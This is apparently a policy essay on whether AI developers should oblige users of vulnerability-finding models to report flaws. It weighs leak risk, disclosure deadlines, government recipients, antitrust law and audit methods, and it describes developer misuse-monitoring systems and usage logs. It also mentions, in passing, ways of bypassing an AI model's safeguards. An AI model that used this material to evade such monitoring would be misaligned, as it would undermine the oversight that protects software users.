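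Tools for sorting reports could help both maintainers and finders. If Cisco's checking agent removes most false alarms before a report goes out, maintainers won't have to. Users could also avoid sending duplicates by sharing a confidential list of what they have already reported. The US government has started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

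That kind of advice is becoming more valuable to the hospital. According to the May update, a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing. A small IT department cannot install all of them at once. The firm that found a flaw often knows whether the model built a working attack. If it did, the firm could tell customers to install that update first, without publishing the attack. Sending that message takes very little effort.

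Sharing methods has a less certain effect. A firm with its own code and engineers can turn a better search method into repairs fairly quickly, as the Claude Security figures suggest. An overloaded volunteer who receives the same method mostly gets more candidates to check. Software makers without early access, such as the scanner company, would therefore gain most from shared methods.

None of this shows whether a duty to share would work better than the present terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly imposes such a duty, so nobody can compare users who have it with similar users who don't. A comparison of sharing before and after Glasswing's terms were loosened in May 2026 would be hard to interpret, because the first 90-day disclosure periods were approaching their end at about the same time, and some 150 organisations joined soon afterwards. Either could have caused a rise in sharing.

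In June, Anthropic could have required half of the new organisations, chosen at random, to report their findings as a condition of access, with the other half as a comparison group. It could do this with the next group it admits. The useful outcome to measure would be how soon other organisations install a fix.

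## Can a duty to share do harm?

A duty to share can make people less safe if it sends unpatched flaws to too many organisations, or to a government that would rather use them than fix them. It can also expose competing firms to antitrust claims. The harm depends mostly on who receives a finding and when, so a carefully drafted duty can avoid much of it.

### How the risk of a leak grows

An employee of any organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw could sell it, an intruder could find it in the organisation's email, or somebody could forward it to the wrong list. Suppose each organisation that hears about the PDF flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it before the patch comes out, and that leaks happen independently. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then

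1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 50 recipients this is about 39%. The table also shows what happens if each recipient is ten times more careful.

| Organisations told | 1% chance of a leak from each | 0.1% chance from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Project Glasswing has had roughly 200 member organisations since June. Each percentage is for a single flaw, so a programme that sent hundreds of unpatched flaws to all its members would almost certainly leak some of them, even at the percentages in the right-hand column.

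The 1% is only an illustration, and real recipients vary a lot. Leaks also aren't fully independent. If all the recipients read reports on one website, a single break-in there exposes every flaw, however careful they are. Vetting helps but is not enough, since Microsoft's programme for security companies has had at least one leak despite its nondisclosure agreements.

A leak mostly hurts organisations that nobody warned. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the PDF library, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own before the patch. If the bank tells only the maintainer, the chance that attackers learn of the flaw is about 21%, which leaves an average of 2,100 organisations exposed. If the bank also tells 49 other users and they all protect themselves at once, those 49 are better off, but the risk to the other 9,951 rises to 52%, and the average number exposed rises to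 about 5,100.

The result is different if a recipient can protect many others. Suppose the bank tells the maintainer and one security company, whose email filter can block the malicious PDFs for half of the library's users. The chance that attackers learn of the flaw is then about 22%, but only 5,000 organisations are still vulnerable, so the average falls to about 1,100 organisations. Microsoft's programme follows this reasoning, which suggests choosing early recipients by how many others they can protect rather than by whether they belong to the same group.

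Secrecy also protects people less when attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. If attackers have a 20% chance of finding it themselves, telling 50 organisations instead of one adds 31 percentage points to the risk. If they have a 60% chance, it adds 15. Wider sharing therefore does less harm as capable models spread, though it still does some in this example.

### Sharing less than the whole flaw

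The simplest remedy is to require users to tell only the maintainer until a patch exists. This keeps the number of recipients close to one, and the maintainer needs the details anyway.

Other organisations can often protect themselves without the full details of a flaw. For example, a hospital's security software can use a detection rule to block any PDF with a certain malformed field, even if the hospital doesn't know how the attack works. But a skilled attacker who reads the rule may work out the flaw, so the rule is safer inside a security company's product than on a public list. A patch reveals even more. Attackers can now quickly work out the flaw from it, so sharing a patch instead of the details helps only those who install it promptly.

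Users can also learn that a flaw exists without learning what it is. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish a notice roughly a week after reporting a flaw. The notice includes the software maker, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. If the bank's finding led to such a notice, the hospital could list the machines that use the PDF library and plan a time to update them. Attackers would also learn from the notice which code to search, and searching has become much cheaper since 2025. This risk is smaller for a famous library, which attackers are probably searching already, than for an obscure one.

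### What shorter deadlines change

The remaining remedy is to delay wider release, but specialists now want shorter delays. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a software maker that issued a patch within 90 days got another 30 days before the details became public. The November 2026 policy replaces this with a fixed number of days from the report, whether or not a patch exists. The table compares the two policies for a maker that takes 20, 47 or 83 days to produce a patch.

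| Patch issued | Details public under the old policy | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, a maker that patches quickly gets more time before publication than it used to. By 2028, if a maker takes 47 days to patch a flaw, the details will be published 17 days before the patch is ready.

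Software makers Project Zero consulted objected to an immediate cut in the disclosure deadline. They said it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still improving their repair processes. They also feared that staff would fix flaws with deadlines before worse flaws without them, and that some makers would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has short-term benefits, which is why the deadline is shortened in stages.

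The new policy removes most negotiation. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and arguing with each maker about whether a flaw counted as fixed had become unmanageable. It will still track repairs, but they won't affect the disclosure date. Severity won't affect it either, because a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, will allow less time for the most serious flaws. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that makers could not repair with an ordinary update.

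An AI developer should be wary of copying this policy into its access terms. Silvanovich assumes that reports are serious, readable and reproducible, and thinks makers can reasonably treat poor ones differently. Many of the reports from AI users would be poorer than Project Zero's, and many would go to volunteers who are already overloaded. If the terms made users publish everything after 30 days, attackers could use a flaw against a hospital before a volunteer had time to read the report.

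The duty could avoid this by setting separate deadlines for telling the maintainer and for publication. The bank might have seven days to report the PDF flaw to the maintainer, while a coordinator decided when to publish it. A shorter secrecy period does make leaks less likely when a group shares flaws before they are patched. If the risk of a leak is proportional to time, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk with 50 recipients from 39% to about 15%.

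### When the state is a recipient

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, and the reports reach China's intelligence service. The rules cover flaws in a company's own products and in products it uses. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that demonstrates an attack.

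*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. That team passes information about flaws to a group of partners, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is a military contractor connected to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

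This shows that the intelligence service can see the reports, but not that it has used any particular one in an attack. Other evidence suggests that it probably has. Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that the intelligence service, which ran an older database of flaws, had held back serious ones from publication so that hackers could use them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress, states without qualification that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government.

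The older database is also an exchange that requires contributions. Its 151 partner companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think the intelligence service almost certainly assesses the flaws for use in attacks. A contribution requirement can evidently bring in real flaws, but here the recipient has good reason to leave some unfixed.

Chinese regulators have also penalised a company under the 48-hour rule even though its engineer followed coordinated disclosure. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, open-source code used in an enormous number of programs, and reported it to the maintainers. The regulators then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not told the ministry. For the bank, the equivalent would be losing access to the AI model for telling the PDF library's maintainer before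 telling the government.

A sharing obligation doesn't have to work this way, because an AI developer can choose recipients who want the flaw fixed. But the law may require those recipients to report it. If the bank warns a scanner manufacturer that does business in China, the manufacturer must report the flaw to the ministry within 48 hours. Assuming the manufacturer obeys the law, the chance that it passes the flaw on is close to 100%, rather than 1%. If the patch takes 30 days, the ministry could know about the flaw for four weeks before other users can fix it. For this reason, it makes sense that Microsoft decided to give partners under such laws only a few hours' notice before a patch.

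### How the US government decides

The United States does not generally require companies to hand over the software flaws they find, but its own agencies find and buy flaws and use some of them for spying and attacks. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main hacking agency, considered some flaws so dangerous that it wanted to tell the software makers.

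Under a charter published in 2017, an agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the software maker within seven working days. If they keep it secret, they review the decision every year.

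Civilian departments therefore get a say, which makes the process more balanced than the Chinese system. But outsiders cannot check how well it works. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept. According to the charter, agreements with companies or foreign partners may also restrict what the government can disclose.

Governments can leak too. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools. In April 2017 the thieves published an exploit for the flaw, and the next month the WannaCry malware used it to spread, disrupting British hospitals and many other organisations. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

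This process would matter if a sharing obligation named a US agency as a recipient. The obvious candidate is Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it brings together the White House, CISA, and the Treasury and Defense departments. When it launched in July, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Nothing public suggests that Gold Eagle supplies flaws for attacks. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a foreign company would reasonably want a written rule against supplying flaws for attacks before it sent anything.

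AI may make governments more tempted to exploit the flaws reported to them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could reduce the number of flaws available to government hackers. An intelligence service with fewer flaws to exploit would value early access to those that others find. Healey and Daniel argue that the US process should change because AI is finding so many flaws.

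### Who could receive reports across borders?

Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, and the PDF library has users in nearly all of them. A German hospital may not want an American agency to learn of the flaw first, and an American utility may have the same objection to a foreign agency.

No recipient is entirely independent of governments. CERT/CC depends largely on US government funding. ENISA's reporting platform shares what it receives with national emergency teams. ISACs are closer to their members than to the state, but most serve one sector and many serve mainly one country. China's emergency team has incident-response contracts with 31 countries, and Cary and Del Rosso could not establish whether the contracts let it collect information about flaws.

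A better approach is to limit how much any recipient must be trusted. If the maintainer gets the details first and governments hear about the flaw only when the patch comes out, a government gains little that the public does not. The maintainer also repairs the flaw regardless of what any agency would prefer. However, governments get no head start in protecting their own hospitals and networks. An exception for flaws already under attack would reduce this problem, because attackers already know about those flaws and defenders need the details quickly.

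If the maintainer is itself a company in China, the bank still cannot get the flaw fixed at the source without triggering the 48-hour deadline. If the code is open, the bank could write a patch and send it with the report, so that users get a fix sooner. If the code is closed, the bank may have to accept the risk.

Contracts can help a little. An AI developer could require recipients to use reports only for defence and to declare any legal duty to pass them on. A promise of confidentiality doesn't override a law, but a declaration would let the bank take that duty into account before deciding what to send.

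### Could sharing break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Singh argues that Glasswing risks breaking it in two ways.

Sharing technical data and best practices in private could lead competing firms to align their behaviour at the expense of firms outside the group. The US Department of Justice has made clear that exchanging information can break the law even if the firms never fix a price.

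The other concern is that only some companies can use the model. Google can use it to secure its browser while makers of rival browsers wait for access, and CrowdStrike gets the same advantage over smaller security firms. Singh thinks a court might see this as a joint refusal to deal with rivals, which can be illegal regardless of any benefits. She also suspects that companies may exaggerate a model's dangers to justify restricting who can use it.

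The argument about exclusivity has weakened since she made it in April, because Anthropic has widened access and relaxed its limits on sharing. A supplier also usually has the right to choose its own customers. There would be a joint refusal only if the members had agreed with each other, or with Anthropic, to keep rivals out.

A duty to share could ease or worsen either problem. If Google had to report flaws in open-source code to its maintainers, competing browsers that used the code would get the patch too. If members had to share only with each other, the duty would widen the gap that worries Singh.

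### The trouble with "give-to-get"

In a give-to-get exchange, a firm shares its data on the understanding that its competitors will share theirs. ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition* summarises work by Roger Blair and Javier Donna on recent court cases, including two about casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. They find that an information exchange is stronger evidence of an illegal conspiracy when the data are sensitive and when the firms have a give-to-get understanding.

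Any rule that withholds benefits from firms that don't contribute comes close to a give-to-get exchange, in which firms must share data to receive it. This deters free-riding, but it also makes the exchange look more like a conspiracy. Data about software flaws are less competitively sensitive than data about prices, however. A hotel that knows its rivals' room prices can use them to raise its own, but knowing about a flaw in a PDF library doesn't let a bank charge higher fees.

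Sharing security information can harm competition. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing leaves firms under less pressure to cut prices, which is one reason they share. That would be an antitrust concern. Reports about flaws in a rival's unreleased product could also reveal the rival's plans, and consultancies compete partly on their search methods.

Firms cannot defend sharing under antitrust law just by saying that it makes people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case to argue that the law may not let agencies weigh safety against harm to competition. Firms have a stronger defense if they can show that the exchange does not restrict competition.

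### What protection firms have

Firms can probably show this for most reports about flaws and attacks. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. The 2015 information-sharing law adds statutory protection for as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

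The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that the 2014 statement concentrates on items such as threat signatures and internet addresses, with much less on newer kinds of information, such as ways of bypassing an AI model's safeguards. The bank's PDF flaw fits the statement's purpose well, but the instructions that got the model to find it fit less well.

A group that wants more certainty can request a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Singh recommends this for Glasswing. The department could examine how long exclusivity lasts, what members exchange, and whether the security reasons for restricting access are genuine. It can also move quickly, as it did for medical suppliers that worked together during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a letter doesn't rule out later enforcement or private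 lawsuits.

Private lawsuits are a real possibility. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Reporting flaws is very different from slowing development, but a company's lawyers may become cautious about any agreement among AI rivals while such a case is open.

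Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the fear is unfounded. He proposes guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. One of these, a US law on joint research, reduces the damages firms face if they lose an antitrust case, provided they notified the government of the venture. Felstead mainly discusses cooperation between AI developers, including sharing safety methods and information about incidents. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model would need broader legal protection.

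In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors but left their 2014 cybersecurity statement in force. They opened a consultation on replacement guidelines on 23 February 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information and data sharing among the topics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning conditions under which firms could cooperate without fear of an antitrust case. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked for one that covers sharing information about cyber threats.

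In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, suggests where the limits should be. He would exclude agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need. He would also exclude rules that shut out rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. He recommends safeguards such as removing names, combining data and using an independent administrator. The bank could meet most of these conditions by reporting the PDF flaw through an ISAC that removes the bank's name and sends the report to the maintainer.

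The consultation had apparently produced no new guidelines by mid-November. At that time, most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but several still wanted guidance or prompt review letters. They were asked about slowing the release of new AI abilities, so they would presumably be no more worried about reporting software flaws.

The dispute over that larger question could delay guidance on the smaller one. AI companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But firms may not need an exemption. In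 *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

An AI developer would therefore face fairly little antitrust risk if it required users to report flaws to maintainers. Requiring competing consultancies to share their search methods with each other would be much riskier, and the developer would be wise to get a review letter first.

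## How could compliance be checked?

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can record what users ask and what the model answers. ISACs have no comparable record, because their members make discoveries on their own systems and submit only what they choose. A developer could use its record to catch users who withhold findings. But users may not have read or believed what the model wrote, and large customers have been pressing developers not to keep such records.

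### What a usage log holds

Suppose the bank's engineers give the model the PDF library's code and it finds a flaw. The log then contains the code, their instructions and the model's description of the flaw and its location. If they ask for a demonstration the next day and a patch the day after, the log contains those requests too. Anyone who read these entries could be fairly sure that the bank knew about the flaw, and could ask why it hadn't told the maintainer.

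Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic keeps such records for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has stored prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for most business customers that previously had "zero data retention", under which it stored neither. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each viewing. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the records, unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

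The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention, although exempt organisations can use it for internal work with zero retention. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, made zero-retention organisations ineligible. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. A developer could add a sharing obligation to that trade, but it would have to tell users that it would also check their data for unreported flaws, because Anthropic says it collects the data to detect misuse, which is a different purpose.

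Thirty days is also a short time to keep logs for checking compliance. If an auditor came every three months, about two-thirds of the quarter's records would already be gone. If users had 30 days to report a flaw, Anthropic would delete the evidence just as the report was due. It would need to save a short record of each finding before deleting the log, or keep findings longer than the rest of the log.

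Even a complete log overstates what a user has found, because some of the model's findings are false alarms. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the open-source findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but a user's raw list could contain a much higher share of false alarms. The log also may not show whether the bank's engineers tested a finding and rejected it, or confirmed it and hid it.

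The log can also understate what a user has found. The model might only point to a suspicious piece of code, and an engineer might find the flaw by hand a week later. The engineer could also take the hint to another company's model, or to one running on the bank's own machines. In April, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* said that publicly available models weaker than Mythos could already find serious flaws that earlier reviews had missed. A bank that wanted to hide its findings could use the gated model to decide where to look and finish the work elsewhere.

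### When customers hold the logs

Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company said the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. OpenAI was then testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or responses.

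On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), after business customers raised concerns about how the company would store and review their information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A public beta for eligible customers opened on 23 November.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer using the system can keep its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic, because an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. When the software flags a risk, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your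 data*). The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

This should work well against a criminal who has stolen the bank's password, since the bank also wants to catch the criminal, but it would work badly if the bank itself were hiding the PDF flaw, because the alert would go to the bank. According to The Stack, customers also store the data under their own retention policies, so the bank might delete the evidence before an auditor arrived. Many large banks may choose this arrangement. Anthropic says it spoke to every American bank classed as globally systemically important.

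Either company's system could still support a sharing obligation if it also notified an auditor when a user had apparently confirmed a serious flaw in somebody else's code. Software that can recognise an attack spread over several conversations could probably recognise that a user had asked for both a demonstration and a patch for the same flaw. The notice would identify the user and the date but give no details of the flaw, and the auditor would compare the number of notices with the number of reports. The monitoring this needs already exists, but neither company has announced such notices, and some of them would be wrong.

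### Auditing a sample

Specialists cannot check every finding, so an audit would have to use a sample. Software would list the findings in a user's log for the quarter, and the auditor would pick some at random so that the user could not predict which. For each one, a specialist would check whether the flaw was real, whether the obligation covered it, and whether the right recipient got a report in time. The user would then have a chance to explain any gaps.

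Suppose the list contains 1,000 findings, including 100 that the user should have reported but withheld, and the auditor picks 50 at random. The chance that the first pick is not a withheld finding is 900/1,000. If it is not, the chance for the second is 899/999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives the chance that the audit misses every withheld finding, which is about 0.5%. If the user has withheld only 20, the chance is about 35%. The table also includes smaller numbers of withheld findings and a larger sample.

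| Findings withheld, out of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 50 misses all of them | Chance that a sample of 200 misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 20 | 35% | 1% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 1 | 95% | 80% |

Random sampling therefore catches users who conceal a lot but usually misses a single embarrassing flaw. With a sample of 50, the chance of catching a particular hidden finding is 5%. That is above the 3.75% needed in the earlier example when the bank had no good substitute for the model, but far below the 37.5% needed when a rival model was nine-tenths as useful.

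The auditor can do much better by sampling only the serious findings. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 findings are serious, and the user has withheld 20 of those 100. A sample of 50 serious findings would miss all 20 less than once in ten million audits. The minor findings would go unchecked, but they matter much less to the hospital.

Audits mainly require skilled labour. If a specialist needs a day to reproduce each flaw, a sample of 50 takes ten working weeks. Expert review already limits how fast Anthropic can disclose flaws, and audits would need the same specialists, so they could slow the reporting they were meant to protect. An auditor could reduce the work by starting with the user's test notes and reproducing only the doubtful cases.

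### Concealment or ignorance?

An audit can reveal that a firm failed to report something without revealing why. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) analyses this problem for laws that require firms to report breaches.

In their model, attackers who break into one firm can spread to another. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. If attackers get in, the firm may or may not notice, and if it notices, it decides whether to tell the authorities. Reporting has a cost, such as paperwork or bad publicity. The authorities audit some of the firms that reported nothing. An audit always uncovers a break-in, and the firm must then bear both the cost of disclosure and a sanction. A firm that has noticed a break-in does at least as well by reporting it when

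*a* ≥ *q* / (*q* + *S*)

where *a* is the chance of an audit, *q* is the cost of disclosure and *S* is the sanction. With the bank's net disclosure cost of $150,000 and its $4 million of access at stake, the minimum is about 3.6%. This is slightly lower than the earlier 3.75%, because here a firm that is caught must also pay the cost of disclosure.

If the sanction only equals the cost of disclosure, the authorities must audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so enforcement would have required 40,000 audits.

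A larger sanction reduces the number of audits but increases the loss to each innocent firm that is caught. An auditor can't distinguish a firm that never noticed a break-in from one that noticed and kept quiet. Laube and Böhme assumed in their illustrations that firms miss 20% of break-ins, so even a firm that reported everything it knew about would sometimes face sanctions. At the minimum audit rate, the average loss to a firm that missed a break-in is *q* whatever the sanction, because larger sanctions fall on fewer of these firms.

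Laube and Böhme concluded that without audits, no sanction is large enough to make firms report break-ins if disclosure costs them anything. That seems too pessimistic, since most sponsors of clinical trials submitted their results without any fines. Laube and Böhme also found that too many audits can make firms overspend on security. A law with audits is most likely to benefit society if break-ins spread easily, disclosure is cheap, firms are good at detecting break-ins, and the authorities can turn reports into useful advice. They found no good evidence on whether authorities can do this.

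Usage logs make it easier to tell whether a firm concealed a vulnerability or didn't know about it. A log may contain a dated request for a patch, whereas someone auditing a break-in without logs has to infer what the firm knew. But if the model gave the firm 1,000 possible vulnerabilities and its engineers read only 200, the log may not show which ones they read.

The obligation could reduce this ambiguity by requiring users to mark every serious candidate as confirmed, rejected or unchecked within a set time. Failing to mark a candidate would break the rule even if nobody had read it. If the bank marked the PDF flaw as rejected, the auditor could check this by trying to reproduce the flaw. A single wrong rejection might be an honest mistake, so the auditor would have to consider how often the bank rejected real flaws and whether those mistakes benefited the bank.

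### Sealing a finding at discovery

A public ledger like Anthropic's could be another way to check users. Before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw it has found in open-source software, it lists a hash of the finding in the ledger. The hash is a string of 128 characters that a standard mathematical function, SHA-3-512, computes from a document containing the project, the exact version of the code, the time of discovery, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings. Changing a single comma in the document would produce a completely different hash, so the hash can be used to identify the exact document.

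This suits findings that nobody can safely publish yet. In April, Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because they had no patches.

To check users, the developer's software could seal each finding as soon as the model produced it and send the resulting string to an auditor. Each sealed document should include a random number, so that nobody could work out the contents of a short document by testing guesses against the string. After the reporting deadline, the user would have to give the auditor each document, with either proof that it had reported the flaw or a reason why it had not. The auditor would notice if the user failed to hand one over. The developer could still delete the original prompts after 30 days, as long as someone kept the sealed documents.

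Sealing also fixes the date of discovery. Firms with legal deadlines for disclosing a breach may have an incentive to manipulate information about it to delay publication, according to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*. If the auditor had received the string in March, the bank could not claim in June that it had only just found the PDF flaw. Anthropic's ledger is weaker on this point because its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first published a string.

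A fingerprint proves that a document has not changed, but not that the user sealed every finding. If the bank's engineers chose what to seal, they could leave out the PDF flaw, so the developer's software should do the sealing. Sealing also misses flaws the engineers found by hand or with another model.

Users could also abuse the rules for withdrawing entries. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if, for example, it retracts the finding or discovers that the flaw was already known. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the string and the date, so they cannot judge whether the reason was good. Anyone auditing users should therefore also open a sample of withdrawn findings.

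### Checks that do not need a log

An auditor can also scan the same code and compare the results with what the user reported. This works even if the user kept no logs or finished its work with another model. Suppose the auditor finds 30 serious flaws in the version of the PDF library that the bank scanned, and the bank reported 20 of them. The bank may have hidden the other ten, or its scan may have missed them, since a model can give different answers each time it runs. The bank is more likely to have hidden flaws if other banks that scanned the same code typically reported 28 of the 30 than if they typically reported 20.

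A new scan costs money, both for the model and for people to check its output. But some of that spending directly improves security, because the auditor can send the ten missing flaws to the maintainer. Open-source libraries suit this method best because anyone can scan them, whereas the scanner company would have to give the auditor its private code.

Auditors can also check compliance against public records, which takes less work. When a maintainer patches a flaw or an entry appears in the CVE catalogue, software can search users' sealed documents for the same flaw. If the bank's model described the flaw in March and someone else reported it in June, the auditor can ask the bank what happened in between. This method catches concealment only when someone else has since found the flaw, but those are the flaws that attackers were most likely to have been able to find too.

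The records are also incomplete and untidy. By November, Anthropic's open-source findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 identifiers in a separate catalogue run by GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice, and one flaw can have several identifiers. For example, Anthropic lists two CVE numbers for a single finding in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. A person would therefore need to check the software's matches before anyone accused the bank.

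A third option is to have a senior officer sign a quarterly statement giving the number of serious flaws the organisation had confirmed and reported, with reasons for any it had not reported. Anthropic already asks applicants to attest to their security controls, and firms that want to use its models to serve customers must name an officer who signs off. Requiring a signature makes one person responsible for asking the engineers, and a false statement is easier to punish than silence, though a signature does not detect anything by itself. The statements would also have given Anthropic a complete count of its partners' findings, which its survey did not.

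Employees may know things that no record contains. If a manager told the bank's engineers to keep quiet about the PDF flaw, one of them could tell an independent body. The access agreement would have to stop the bank from using its confidentiality rules to punish that engineer. The engineer could identify the finding by its sealed string, so the complaint would not reveal the flaw. A whistleblower channel costs little to run, but it may produce few reports, because an employer can easily guess the source when only three people knew. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat them as a reason to investigate.

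### Who should do the checking?

Each possible checker has a different conflict of interest.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Runs the model and can restrict access | Sells access and may compete with users |
| Government body | Can have legal power to demand evidence | May want to exploit flaws, and may itself be a user |
| ISAC | Already handles members' sensitive reports | Often depends on members' fees and usually covers one sector |
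| Independent auditor | Need not have a stake in access or in the flaws | Needs access to secrets, and someone has to pay for it |

The developer's conflict of interest is a practical concern. Less than three months after its retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced a way for customers to keep the data themselves. The new design may well be better for everyone, but the change shows that large customers can alter the terms of monitoring. Anthropic also sells its own product for finding flaws, so a consultancy has good reason to object to Anthropic's staff reading how it searches for them.

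A government body would have more authority over large customers. The US government already helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, the program's top tier. But if the government also audited findings, it would see unpatched flaws, which could deter users, especially foreign ones. An ISAC would be easier for its members to accept, but it might hesitate to accuse a bank whose fees it needed.

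An independent auditor is probably the best choice for reading samples. Hurel and colleagues list risks in the similar case of outside evaluators who test AI models, such as accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. Their remedies include giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and minimising the data they receive. An auditor could work under the same rules, receiving the 50 sampled findings instead of the whole log, reading them on the user's own systems and losing access when the audit ends.

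If the bank chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. The developer could instead collect a fee from every user and let an outside body assign the auditors. The developer's software could seal findings and count reports without its staff reading them. The developer would still impose the penalties, but it would follow a schedule published in advance, leaving it less room to excuse an important customer.

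### Penalties short of expulsion

Expelling a hospital or power company for hiding flaws would put its patients or customers at risk, so the threat of expulsion is least credible against the organisations whose security matters most.

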